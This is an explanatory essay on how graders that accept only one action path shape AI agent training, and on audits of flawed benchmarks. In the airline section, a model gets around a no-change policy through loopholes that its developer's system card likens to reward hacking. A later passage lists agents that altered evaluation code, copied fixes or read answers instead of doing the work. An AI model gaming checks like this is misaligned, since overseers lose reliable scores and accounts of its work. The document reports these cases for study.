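# What single-path tasks teach AI agents: rigid procedure or judgment

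## What a single-path task is and how agents are trained on one

A single-path task is a training or test task that gives an AI agent credit for only one sequence of actions, even if other sequences would do the job. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a database search or a command line, and uses the result to choose its next call. Developers train agents on thousands of automatically scored tasks, and some of the scores depend on how closely the agent's work matches one recorded solution. An agent trained this way might learn to judge what each situation needs, or it might only learn to repeat procedures.

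A refund at a shop's support desk shows the parts of a single-path task. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent has tools for checking the customer's identity, reading the refund policy, issuing a refund, registering a return, ordering a replacement and sending a confirmation that also closes the ticket. The tools, the shop's database and the rules that determine what each call does make up the *environment*. The sequence of actions in one attempt is the agent's *path*, which many papers call a trajectory. The task's writer also recorded one path that works, the *reference path*: check identity, read the policy, refund $40, send the confirmation. A program, model or person, called the *grader*, decides whether an attempt scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing, works through a similar refund and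 separates what the agent says from what it does. For example, an agent can announce a booking that isn't in the database.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives these parts a standard notation. At step *t* the agent sees a state *s_t* and produces a piece of text as its action *a_t*. The environment returns a reward *r_t* and a new state. The path τ is the list of all states, actions and rewards, and its total reward is R(τ) = r_1 + … + r_T. The agent's *policy*, written π(a_t | s_t, x), is the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the current state and the task prompt *x*. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected R(τ). In many agent tasks the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end. The grader then supplies the entire training signal, which can depend on anything in the path, including the last state,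 the calls, or the order of the calls.

### Why tests double as training material

Developers mostly train agents on such tasks in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce recorded examples. A person or a model solves the refund task once, and training raises the probability of each recorded action given everything that came before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent attempts the task many times without needing a recorded solution, the grader scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of the actions in the attempts that scored well.

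RL therefore needs more verdicts than any team of human reviewers could supply. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, already has what RL requires: a prompt, an environment that resets to the same starting point, and a program that returns a score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building companies for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report that the same tasks are used for RL, benchmarking and producing SFT examples. An employee of one such company guessed that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

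In coding, the tasks used to train agents overlap with those used to test them. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench is one of command-line jobs. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training set of 1,700 new tasks in those two formats, each with hidden checks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 scored environments built from real software issues. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* covers a packaged version of Terminal-Bench 2 with an RL setting that deletes the tests and the solution from disk so that the agent cannot read the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, runs each coding task's own test suite on the final state and gives a reward of 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise.

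SFT can work from a single good path, as Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out. Each SFT example shows one path, although a dataset may include several solutions to the same problem. RL, by contrast, needs attempts that score differently. GRPO, a common RL method, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so a group in which all succeed or all fail gives the model no training signal. The *Rufus-Air* recipe therefore drops tasks that the model solves reliably or never solves.

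### Four things that "single" can mean

Some tasks have *one correct answer*. If the agent is asked how much the customer paid for the kettle, the grader compares its reply with $40. This kind of grader doesn't require a particular method, so the agent can find the figure in the order record, the invoice or the card statement. Barber and Denain's examples include finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb.

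Other tasks have *one accepted end state*. The grader ignores all or most of the reply and inspects the environment once the agent has finished. In the refund case, it might look for one refund of $40 and a closed ticket. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks of this kind. Its grader compares the final database with an annotated goal, and its retail tasks are designed to allow only one database outcome. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), says that the earlier benchmark's instructions help ensure "a single, solvable path". That is true of the changes to the database but hardly of every action, because an agent can look things up in many orders without changing the data. An end-state task is a single-path task only if the environment offers just one route to the accepted state.

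A stricter arrangement accepts only one action at each step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes it for agents that operate phone screens. The model is given the recorded history up to step *i* and predicts the next action, and the grader compares the prediction with the recorded action. The test then continues along the recording, whatever the model predicted. If the model opens the refund policy where the recording has an identity check, the grader marks an error, and the next screen appears as if the check had taken place. Because the model's actions don't affect what comes next, it never has to recover from a mistake. SFT on recordings works the same way, since the model is trained to predict each recorded action from the recorded history before it.

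The last sense is *one accepted full sequence*, in which the agent acts freely and the grader then compares its tool calls with a reference path. LangChain, which publishes software for building agents, offers a strict mode that requires the same calls in the same order. Training rewards based on a reference path often give partial credit instead. *ToolRL* (2025) pairs the agent's calls with the recorded ones and adds up the matches in tool names, parameter names and values. *MATCH* (2026) also compares against a reference sequence, but gives no credit for arguments attached to the wrong tool. Under both, an agent that takes another valid route may receive some reward, but less than one that reproduces the reference path, so RL pushes the agent toward that path.

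### One refund under four graders

A sensible human employee might have made any of these three attempts at the kettle refund. In the first, the agent reads the policy before it checks the customer's identity, and otherwise follows the reference path. In the second, it checks identity and reads the policy, then registers a return for damaged goods, which automatically triggers the same $40 refund, and sends the confirmation. In the third, it checks identity, finds in the policy that cracked goods also qualify for a free next-day replacement, and tells the customer. The customer prefers the replacement, so the agent orders one and closes the ticket.

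Using the rubric in the last row, a human or model judges whether the agent established the customer's identity, followed the policy, and clearly explained an outcome that the customer accepted.

| Grader | Policy read first | Refund through a return | Replacement instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | fails | fails | fails |
| Required steps, any order | passes | fails | fails |
| End state: $40 refunded, ticket closed | passes | passes | fails |
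| Written rubric | passes | passes | passes |

Small differences in how the check is written can change these verdicts. An end-state check that compared the whole database, as *τ-bench* does, might fail the second attempt because of the extra return record. A rubric with the line "the refund was issued" would fail the third. Anthropic reports a case like the third attempt, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a policy loophole that served the user better but failed the flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* as written.

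A looser grader also lets through bad work, so the rows are not ordered from worse graders to better ones. An agent that refunds $40 to a stranger without checking identity leaves the same two entries in the database as a careful agent, and the end-state check passes it. Yao and colleagues concede that a run can also pass when it skips the user's required confirmation. Checks on the steps can miss errors too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes an agent that carried out a $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on its reply, its actions and their order all passed, and only the state check caught the error, because the loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Rubrics scored by a model can handle open-ended work, but Anthropic notes that the verdicts vary from run to run, cost more than a program's and need calibration against human graders.

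The order of steps can also be a real requirement. LangChain's example for strict matching is a policy lookup that must come before an authorization, and 164 of the 555 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* impose an explicit order. A shop may have good reason to require an identity check before any refund, but much less reason to care whether the agent read the policy before or after that check. The exact-sequence grader enforces both orderings.

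Anthropic's guide calls checking for an exact series of tool calls "too rigid", since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators of whole paths still rely mostly on a single reference, which penalizes legitimate alternatives. Among training rewards, the one in *TIER* (2026) is the most permissive. It uses no reference path and gives full credit to any sequence of valid calls that ends in the correct answer, whatever its length and whichever equivalent tools it uses. The reward in *EnvFactory* (2026) is a weighted sum of agreement with the recorded calls and agreement with the final database, minus a penalty for length. Because current practice is mixed, we can't assume that an agent trained by RL met only one accepted path per task.

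### Single paths that nobody intended

A task can also end up with a single path by accident, when the grader checks for something the prompt doesn't mention. Anthropic describes the simplest case, from an audit of Terminal-Bench. The prompt asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at one particular file path, so an agent that saves a correct script anywhere else fails.

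Tests taken from real software projects are prone to a subtler version of this problem. The programmer who fixed the original bug wrote the tests to suit that particular fix, and the benchmark reuses them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A correct fix that uses a different function name fails with an import error before any test can check its behavior. The equivalent in the refund case would be a grader that looked for the reason code "DMG-02" when neither the prompt nor the policy mentioned reason codes.

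Developers try to remove such mismatches. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) aligns the behavior that each task description covers with the behavior that its unit tests check. Pass rates are of limited help in finding mismatches. Anthropic treats a pass rate of zero over many trials as most often the sign of a broken task, but several of Barber and Denain's interviewees were content with one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that depends on a hidden file name would meet that standard if the agent guessed the name once in fifty tries, and from the score alone it would look like an ordinary hard task. RL would then make the agent more likely to guess that name.

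### What counts as rigidity, and what counts as judgment

Following a procedure can be correct, as when an agent checks identity before every refund. *Rigid procedure-following* means repeating a learned action sequence after the situation has made it wrong, blocked or wasteful. It can be seen only when the situation differs from the training tasks, because on matching tasks a rigid agent and a thoughtful one may take the same path.

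*Judgment* is too vague to measure directly, so a study can measure three abilities instead. One is switching to another valid method when the first fails. Suppose the refund tool returns a permanent error but the returns tool still works. An agent shows this ability if it gets the customer the $40 refund by processing a return. Calling the broken tool ten times, or confirming the refund without having issued it, shows rigidity.

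Another ability is changing the plan in response to unexpected information. Here every tool works, but the order record shows that a colleague refunded the kettle yesterday. The test is whether the agent leaves out the second refund. This differs from the first ability because no error message interrupts the old sequence, so the agent has to notice the earlier refund and see that it matters.

The remaining ability is recognizing when to ask or stop. The customer might have bought two kettles at different prices without saying which one cracked, or the refund might exceed what the agent is authorized to issue. The agent would pass by asking the customer in the first case and by handing over to a human in the second. A fair test also includes clear refunds and counts needless questions as errors, because an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on ambiguous requests. Anthropic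 describes the same problem with one-sided tests of web search, where an agent may learn to search for almost everything if every test case calls for a search.

### The causal question

The best way to test whether rewarding a single path causes rigidity would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, rewarding one copy only for the reference path and the other for any valid path. Both would then be tested on the broken refund tool, the earlier refund and the two kettles. If the first copy repeated its old sequence more often, the reward rule would be the likely cause. Few studies come close to this design. Many more train an agent in one setting and report a lower score in another.

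Such a drop doesn't settle the matter because it has several possible causes. The agent may lack a skill the new setting requires. Liu and colleagues had to give their base model extra training before it could do anything useful in two of their four environments, an online shop and a simulated science laboratory. Or the agent may have adapted to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and formats what it reads. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists overfitting to a fixed harness among the known difficulties of RL for agents, so the model's developers vary the harness during training.

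Liu and colleagues also found that adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training improved its scores in other environments, even though the tasks and the rewarded paths stayed the same. A low score in a new setting could therefore reflect rigidity or any of several other faults. To tell them apart, a researcher has to read what the agent did in the new setting, check whether it repeated the old sequence, and compare that with what the same model did before training.

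## Audits of graders that reject working solutions

Graders sometimes mark an agent's attempt as failed when the agent did the job. AI companies and academic groups have read through the failed attempts on several well-known benchmarks to look for these errors. Their audits give an idea of how often graders accept only some of the solutions that work.

### The flight change that failed

People can reasonably disagree about whether the grader was wrong in the flight-booking case in *τ²-Bench*. In the benchmark's airline tasks, the agent plays a customer-service worker, and a second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the person wants and will accept. These tasks come from the original τ-bench, whose instructions were meant to leave only one path to a solution. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the agent must tell the customer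 everything essential as well as pass the database check.

In some tasks, the only correct outcome is to change nothing. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so when a customer with such a ticket asks to move a flight, the answer key requires a refusal.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the model's reasoning about one of these requests, from a distressed customer who wanted to fly two days later. The model noted that it could not modify the booking, but then found that under the policy "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It planned to upgrade the ticket to ordinary economy or business class and then change the flights, which the policy allows in those cabins. The benchmark scored this as a failure, although the customer would have got the new date by paying more.

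Anthropic's system card for the model describes a second way around the rule. The model canceled the reservation and booked a new one on the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this did not count as a modification. The system card also says that, in the upgrade route, the model could downgrade the customer to the cheaper cabin after changing the flights. The model kept finding such gaps across several evaluation checkpoints, though nobody had instructed it to look for them.

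Anthropic's announcement calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The written policy permits each step, the customer gets the flight they need, and the airline collects a higher fare. A grader that fails this attempt penalizes the agent for reading the rules carefully.

The same company's system card is less approving. It describes the route as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, using a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. An airline can sell basic economy cheaply partly because those passengers can't change their plans. If the agent moves the flight and then returns the ticket to basic economy, the restriction no longer protects the airline. Even the announcement acknowledges that similar cleverness elsewhere could count as *reward hacking*, which means gaming a rule or objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

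The policy doesn't state its purpose, so the text alone can't settle the argument. The upgrade is easier to defend than the cancellation, which gets around a ban on changes by giving the change another name. The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every path to a modification. The answer key had depended on an intention that was missing from the policy the agent read. The task therefore resembles one whose tests look for a file in an unstated place, although here a human employee might well have guessed the intention.

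Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected tasks, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, so the faults had hidden a ten-point difference between the two models. The corrections covered several kinds of fault in setup and grading, so the scores don't show how much of the rise came from the loopholes. Anthropic advises against using the original section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

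### Answer keys that break the airline's rules

A wider audit found faults in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks, which suggests that the Opus case was far from the only problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the records of 13 models on all 50 tasks. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then compared the failed attempts with the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

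In nine of the faulty tasks, the answer key contradicted the policy. Several of these keys required a cancellation that the policy did not allow, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Another eight had ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer never specified which reservation to cancel, but the key was based on a particular one. The last eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. It is evidently hard to write a task with exactly one right outcome, even for people trying to.

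The researchers measured the effect of the faulty tasks with pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. The average across the models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty ones. Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail would raise any average, so the increase doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. A separate audit by a team at Amazon is better evidence. It flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers also judged faulty. The two language models flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including many that the researchers judged sound.

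### Decimals and thresholds

In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run with a less constrained scaffold (the harness around the model).

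Kirgis and colleagues put the underestimate from overly strict numerical ranges at 17%, which leaves most of the rise from 42% to 95% to the other fixes and the new scaffold, though people sometimes credit grading alone. The rounding fault also differs from the airline one because it narrowed the set of accepted answers, but an agent could still reach those answers by any method.

METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI models, found that the instructions in several of its own tasks were to optimize something until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only results that exceeded that score. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instructions lost credit and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. The grader therefore penalized models for recognizing when to stop, which is part of judgment.

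Anthropic draws a rule from these cases and from the Terminal-Bench prompt that omitted a script's location. The task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and two experts who judge an attempt independently should reach the same verdict. The METR tasks break this rule in a particularly misleading way because the grader enforced a different requirement from the one stated in their descriptions.

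### Tests written for one programmer's fix

Software benchmarks have had the most thorough audits. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported in 2024 that these tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. The company had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified.

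Many faults remained after the cleaning. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and published a second audit. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of the 138.

The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that required specific implementation details, such as a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests covered all three bugs but the description mentioned only one, so models often made the requested fix and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

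OpenAI's summary says that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject functionally correct submissions. The narrower figure, for problems whose tests reject working code because of how its author wrote it, is 35.5%. Neither percentage applies to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model found difficult. 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or about 16% of the full 500, and there may be more faulty problems among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would therefore score about 84% at most. The leading score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

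Models can pass such tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes for some tasks. A test that accepts only one hidden solution favors a model that has seen the solution over one that has to work it out, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

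OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. It attributes the overly strict tests to the same cause as before, the reuse of tests written for one particular fix.

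The same audit also found tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the review with AI agents found it in 4.1%. Loosening every test would fix the tasks that reject good code, but it would make these weak tests worse.

### Advice on writing graders

Anthropic recommends that designers generally grade what the agent produces rather than the steps it took. For tasks with several parts, it recommends partial credit, so that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund scores better than one that fails immediately. The company also suggests writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work, but the agent doesn't have to match it. Designers still need to read the transcripts,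 because they can't tell from a low score alone whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend a strict check for simple tasks with one optimal solution. In their example, someone asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and the test requires it to call the web-search tool. An agent that answers from memory rightly fails, because today's weather can't be in its memory. On more complex tasks, a model may take an unexpected but correct path, so they advise against requiring a fixed tool sequence and suggest a looser check of the outcome, for example by another language model.

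Mullen and Gunderman write about tests that engineers use to find which behavior broke after a change to a prompt or a tool. A strict check is useful there because it identifies a single step, and a false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time. If the same check were used as a training reward, it would also push the model toward that step, so advice about testing doesn't automatically apply to training.

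Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) do address training in *REASONING GYM*, a library that generates more than 100 kinds of puzzles and problems for RL, each with a program that checks the answer. One of their design principles is to prefer large solution spaces, because they say these reward general strategies over overfitting and make reward hacking less likely. This is plausible, but their experiments vary the tasks' subject and difficulty and don't compare large solution spaces with small ones.

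A large solution space can also mean either that the grader accepts many answers or that it accepts only one of many possible answers. One of the library's own tasks, spelling a word backward, is of the second kind. Longer words make guessing harder, but each has only one correct reversal, so the task discourages lucky guesses without giving the model practice in choosing between valid solutions.

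### When the order is part of the job

Regulated work gives the best reasons for grading the path. Suppose the support agent refunds the $40 and checks the customer's identity afterward. The agent has completed every required step, and if the customer is genuine, the database looks as it should. If the customer is an impostor, the shop has already paid a stranger. The rule exists to prevent that payment, so checking afterward defeats its purpose. A bank or a pharmacy may also have to show an inspector that its staff made the check every time, even when nothing went wrong.

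An end-state check catches this only if some of the test customers are impostors. To the objection that only outcomes matter in the real world, Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in deployment. A shortcut that was harmless in the test may cause harm in deployment.

They also found that agents with similar scores can differ in how well they keep to a policy under pressure. On 13 of the sound airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. The two had roughly the same pass^5, so an airline comparing them on that score alone would miss the difference.

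Even Anthropic's guide includes required steps in its sample grader for a refund. The agent must verify identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. The grader also inspects the final records, applies a rubric and limits the conversation to ten turns. The example illustrates the available checks, and Anthropic doesn't recommend using all of them at once. Still, it shows that a grader can require certain steps without prescribing the whole path. *τ²-Bench* (Barres et al.) describes a similar optional check, which requires every action in the reference solution to appear somewhere in the conversation.

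A grader can be selective about order in the same way. The kettle refund has four steps: identity check, policy lookup, refund and confirmation. These can occur in 24 orders, and an exact-sequence grader accepts only one. If the shop requires the identity check and the lookup to come before the refund, and the confirmation to come last, two orders remain, since either the check or the lookup can come first. Writing these constraints takes more work than recording one solution because somebody has to decide which parts of the solution were necessary.

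The other argument for stricter graders is that agents cheat. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that copied a repair from a later version of the code, found the answers to security challenges in blog posts, or altered the evaluation code to report success. In another case, an agent asked to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper read the result in a text file and never ran the scripts. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the history left by earlier attempts.

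In each of these cases the agent reached an accepted result by a route the test's designers had not foreseen. The flight upgrade and the working repairs that SWE-bench rejected were also unforeseen routes. A grader that checks only the result can't distinguish a clever solution from a cheat when both produce the same result. Designers can block known cheats, for example by deleting the repository's later history, or they can have a person or a model review the steps the agent took. Kirgis and colleagues favor reviewing the steps, since nobody can predict every shortcut. They add that even code written without cheating can pass its tests and still fall short, as maintainers' reviews have found.

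### Which of these benchmarks serve as training material

An audit shows what a grader rewards, but not what a model would learn from being trained on it. The models in these audits had already been trained, and a failing grade on a test doesn't change a model. Opus 4.5 kept finding its loopholes from one checkpoint to the next while the airline grader marked them as failures. A faulty grader could make an agent rigid only if developers trained the agent on the grader's verdicts or on copies of its reference solutions.

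The published recipes described earlier use RL on new coding tasks that closely copy the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and Hugging Face's packaged version of Terminal-Bench 2 has a setting for RL. The audits don't give a fault rate for the new tasks, whose developers may have checked them more carefully. But tasks that reuse the tests from real code changes start with the weakness that the audits found. The memorized repairs that OpenAI found need not come from training with a grader, because a model can pick them up by reading public code.

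Less is recorded about customer service. Barres and colleagues mention APIGen-MT, which fine-tunes agents for τ-bench. It generates blueprints, sequences of tool calls that depend on one another, and then simulates a conversation for each. An agent trained on these conversations sees one worked path for each request, but τ-bench's grader never scores it during this training. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains tool-using agents by RL, lists τ-bench and *τ²-Bench* among its evaluations. Anthropic's guide likewise discusses CORE-Bench and METR's tasks only as tests.

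When a faulty task enters RL, its effect depends on how often the agent passes it. GRPO gets no signal from a task that every attempt fails, so many of the faulty airline tasks would probably teach an agent very little. A fault has more influence when a few attempts meet the hidden requirement by luck, as with the guessed file name described earlier.

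## How reward for one path changes what an agent tries

How much a narrow grader changes an agent's behavior depends on how the training algorithm uses scores to update the model. RL for language models usually uses a *policy gradient*, which makes the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely and the actions in worse ones less likely. The agent learns only from its own attempts, so RL can't reinforce a method that the agent never tries.

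Liu and colleagues write out GRPO's comparison between attempts for agents that act in many steps. If the agent makes N attempts and attempt *i* earns the total reward R_i, the *advantage* of that attempt is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_N)) / std(R_1, …, R_N)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. A positive advantage raises the probability of the attempt's actions, a negative one lowers it, and a larger number means a stronger push. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't single out the step that earned the reward.

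### Eight attempts to create a folder

Suppose an agent tries eight times to create a folder on a desktop computer. Three attempts use the menu, which is the reference path. Three use a keyboard shortcut that works just as well. In the other two, the agent clicks in the wrong place and creates nothing.

If only using the menu earns a reward, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. A menu attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29. If any valid action earns a reward, the rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.433.

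| Attempt | Advantage if only the menu scores | Advantage if any valid action scores |
|---|---|---|
| Menu (3) | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Shortcut (3) | −0.77 | +0.58 |
| Failure (2) | −0.77 | −1.73 |

The menu-only grader gives a working shortcut the same advantage as a failure, −0.77. Shortcuts get a lower total than failures because the group contains three shortcut attempts and only two failures.

The penalty on the shortcut also grows as the shortcut becomes rarer. In a later group with seven menu attempts and one shortcut, the shortcut's advantage is −2.65. If the grader rewarded any valid action, all eight attempts would earn the same reward and GRPO would change nothing. But the menu-only grader can't penalize the shortcut in a group without a menu attempt, since every attempt then scores 0. The menu-only grader therefore does the most damage to an agent that already knows both methods.

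The example follows a problem that Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *LiteGUI* for small models that operate desktop software. A context menu, a toolbar icon and a hotkey can all do the same job, but a reward based on a single recorded action penalizes a model for choosing one of the others. They instead use a *multi-solution reward*, which gives credit for matching any of several actions that people have verified. Models trained with it did better on live desktop tasks.

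### Narrowing when every correct path scores

In the table, a grader that accepts both methods reinforces them equally only because the agent happened to use each of them three times. Suppose the agent had instead succeeded five times with the menu and once with the shortcut, and failed on the other two attempts. Each success would still have an advantage of +0.58, but the total push would be about 2.9 for the menu and 0.6 for the shortcut. The agent would then use the menu more often in the next group, which would give the menu an even larger share of the reinforcement.

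Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, work this out for RL in which a program checks each answer. The objective is the total probability that the model puts on correct answers. A model that always gives the same correct answer reaches the maximum of 1, and so does one that chooses evenly among a hundred correct answers. Which of these training produces therefore depends on the sampling.

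If the model produces a correct solution *y* with probability π(y), then a group of K attempts contains K·π(y) copies of it on average. For two correct solutions with π(y_1) > π(y_2), the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each update is

η · A⁺ · K · (π(y_1) − π(y_2))

where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage that all correct answers share. The change is positive and grows with the gap, so the more common solution pulls away. A solution whose probability falls well below 1/K then mostly disappears from the groups. With eight attempts per group, for example, a method that the agent uses 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups, and in the other 92% nothing reinforces it.

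Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws colored balls and adds more of whatever colors come up, so colors drawn early become more likely to be drawn again. They checked the argument in a toy environment with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability throughout training. The output that started with the highest probability came to dominate. When all outputs started equally likely, GRPO still settled on one of the correct ones at random.

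Two papers disagree about why training narrows the solutions a model tries. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective of maximizing expected reward causes the collapse, even with perfect exploration. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, answer that equal rewards favor no solution and that the optimization causes the concentration. The second account seems more precise, since a model that divides its choices evenly among correct answers already earns the full expected reward. But both papers point out that the update reinforces common solutions more because they are common.

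### Falling entropy

Researchers often track narrowing through *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The usual starting point is Cui, Zhang and colleagues' *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). According to Lochab and colleagues, it attributes the fall in entropy to a correlation between probability and advantage. Tokens that were already likely also tend to have high advantages, so training makes them likelier still. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes Cui and colleagues' two proposed remedies. Clip-Cov skips the update for a small share of the tokens where this correlation is strongest, and KL-Cov adds a penalty to them.

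Some of the fall may come from *clipping*, a limit GRPO normally places on how far a single update can move a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the limit on increases raised entropy in math training, while removing the limit on decreases lowered it. Two teams whose graders accept the same paths could therefore see different amounts of narrowing if their clipping settings differ.

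Entropy is also a poor guide to how many methods a model uses, because a model can vary its wording while following the same plan every time. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, adding a reward for entropy lowered the variety of equations among correct solutions from 0.182 under plain GRPO to 0.154. Low entropy also does not reliably mean poor performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a training method that drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the resulting models correctly answered 61% (3 billion parameters) and 71% (7 billion parameters) of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark.

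### What pass@k measures

A more direct test is to let the model try each problem many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of the two problems on a test 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is about 94%. After training, it solves one problem 95% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but its pass@8 drops to about 50%.

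In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with their base models on math, programming and visual questions, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct. The RL-trained versions solved more problems at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at *k* = 128 than its RL-trained version.

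A model that gets 128 tries at a problem can reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school math questions. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones.

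Later papers disagree about this conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) repeats the finding in a smaller experiment and states that RL "does not expand" what a model can solve. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured several training runs and found that whether RL expands what a model can solve depends on the run. Some of their runs use Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and others use six standard math benchmarks.

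| Training run | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | up 2.1 points | 0.667 → 0.633 (k = 64) |
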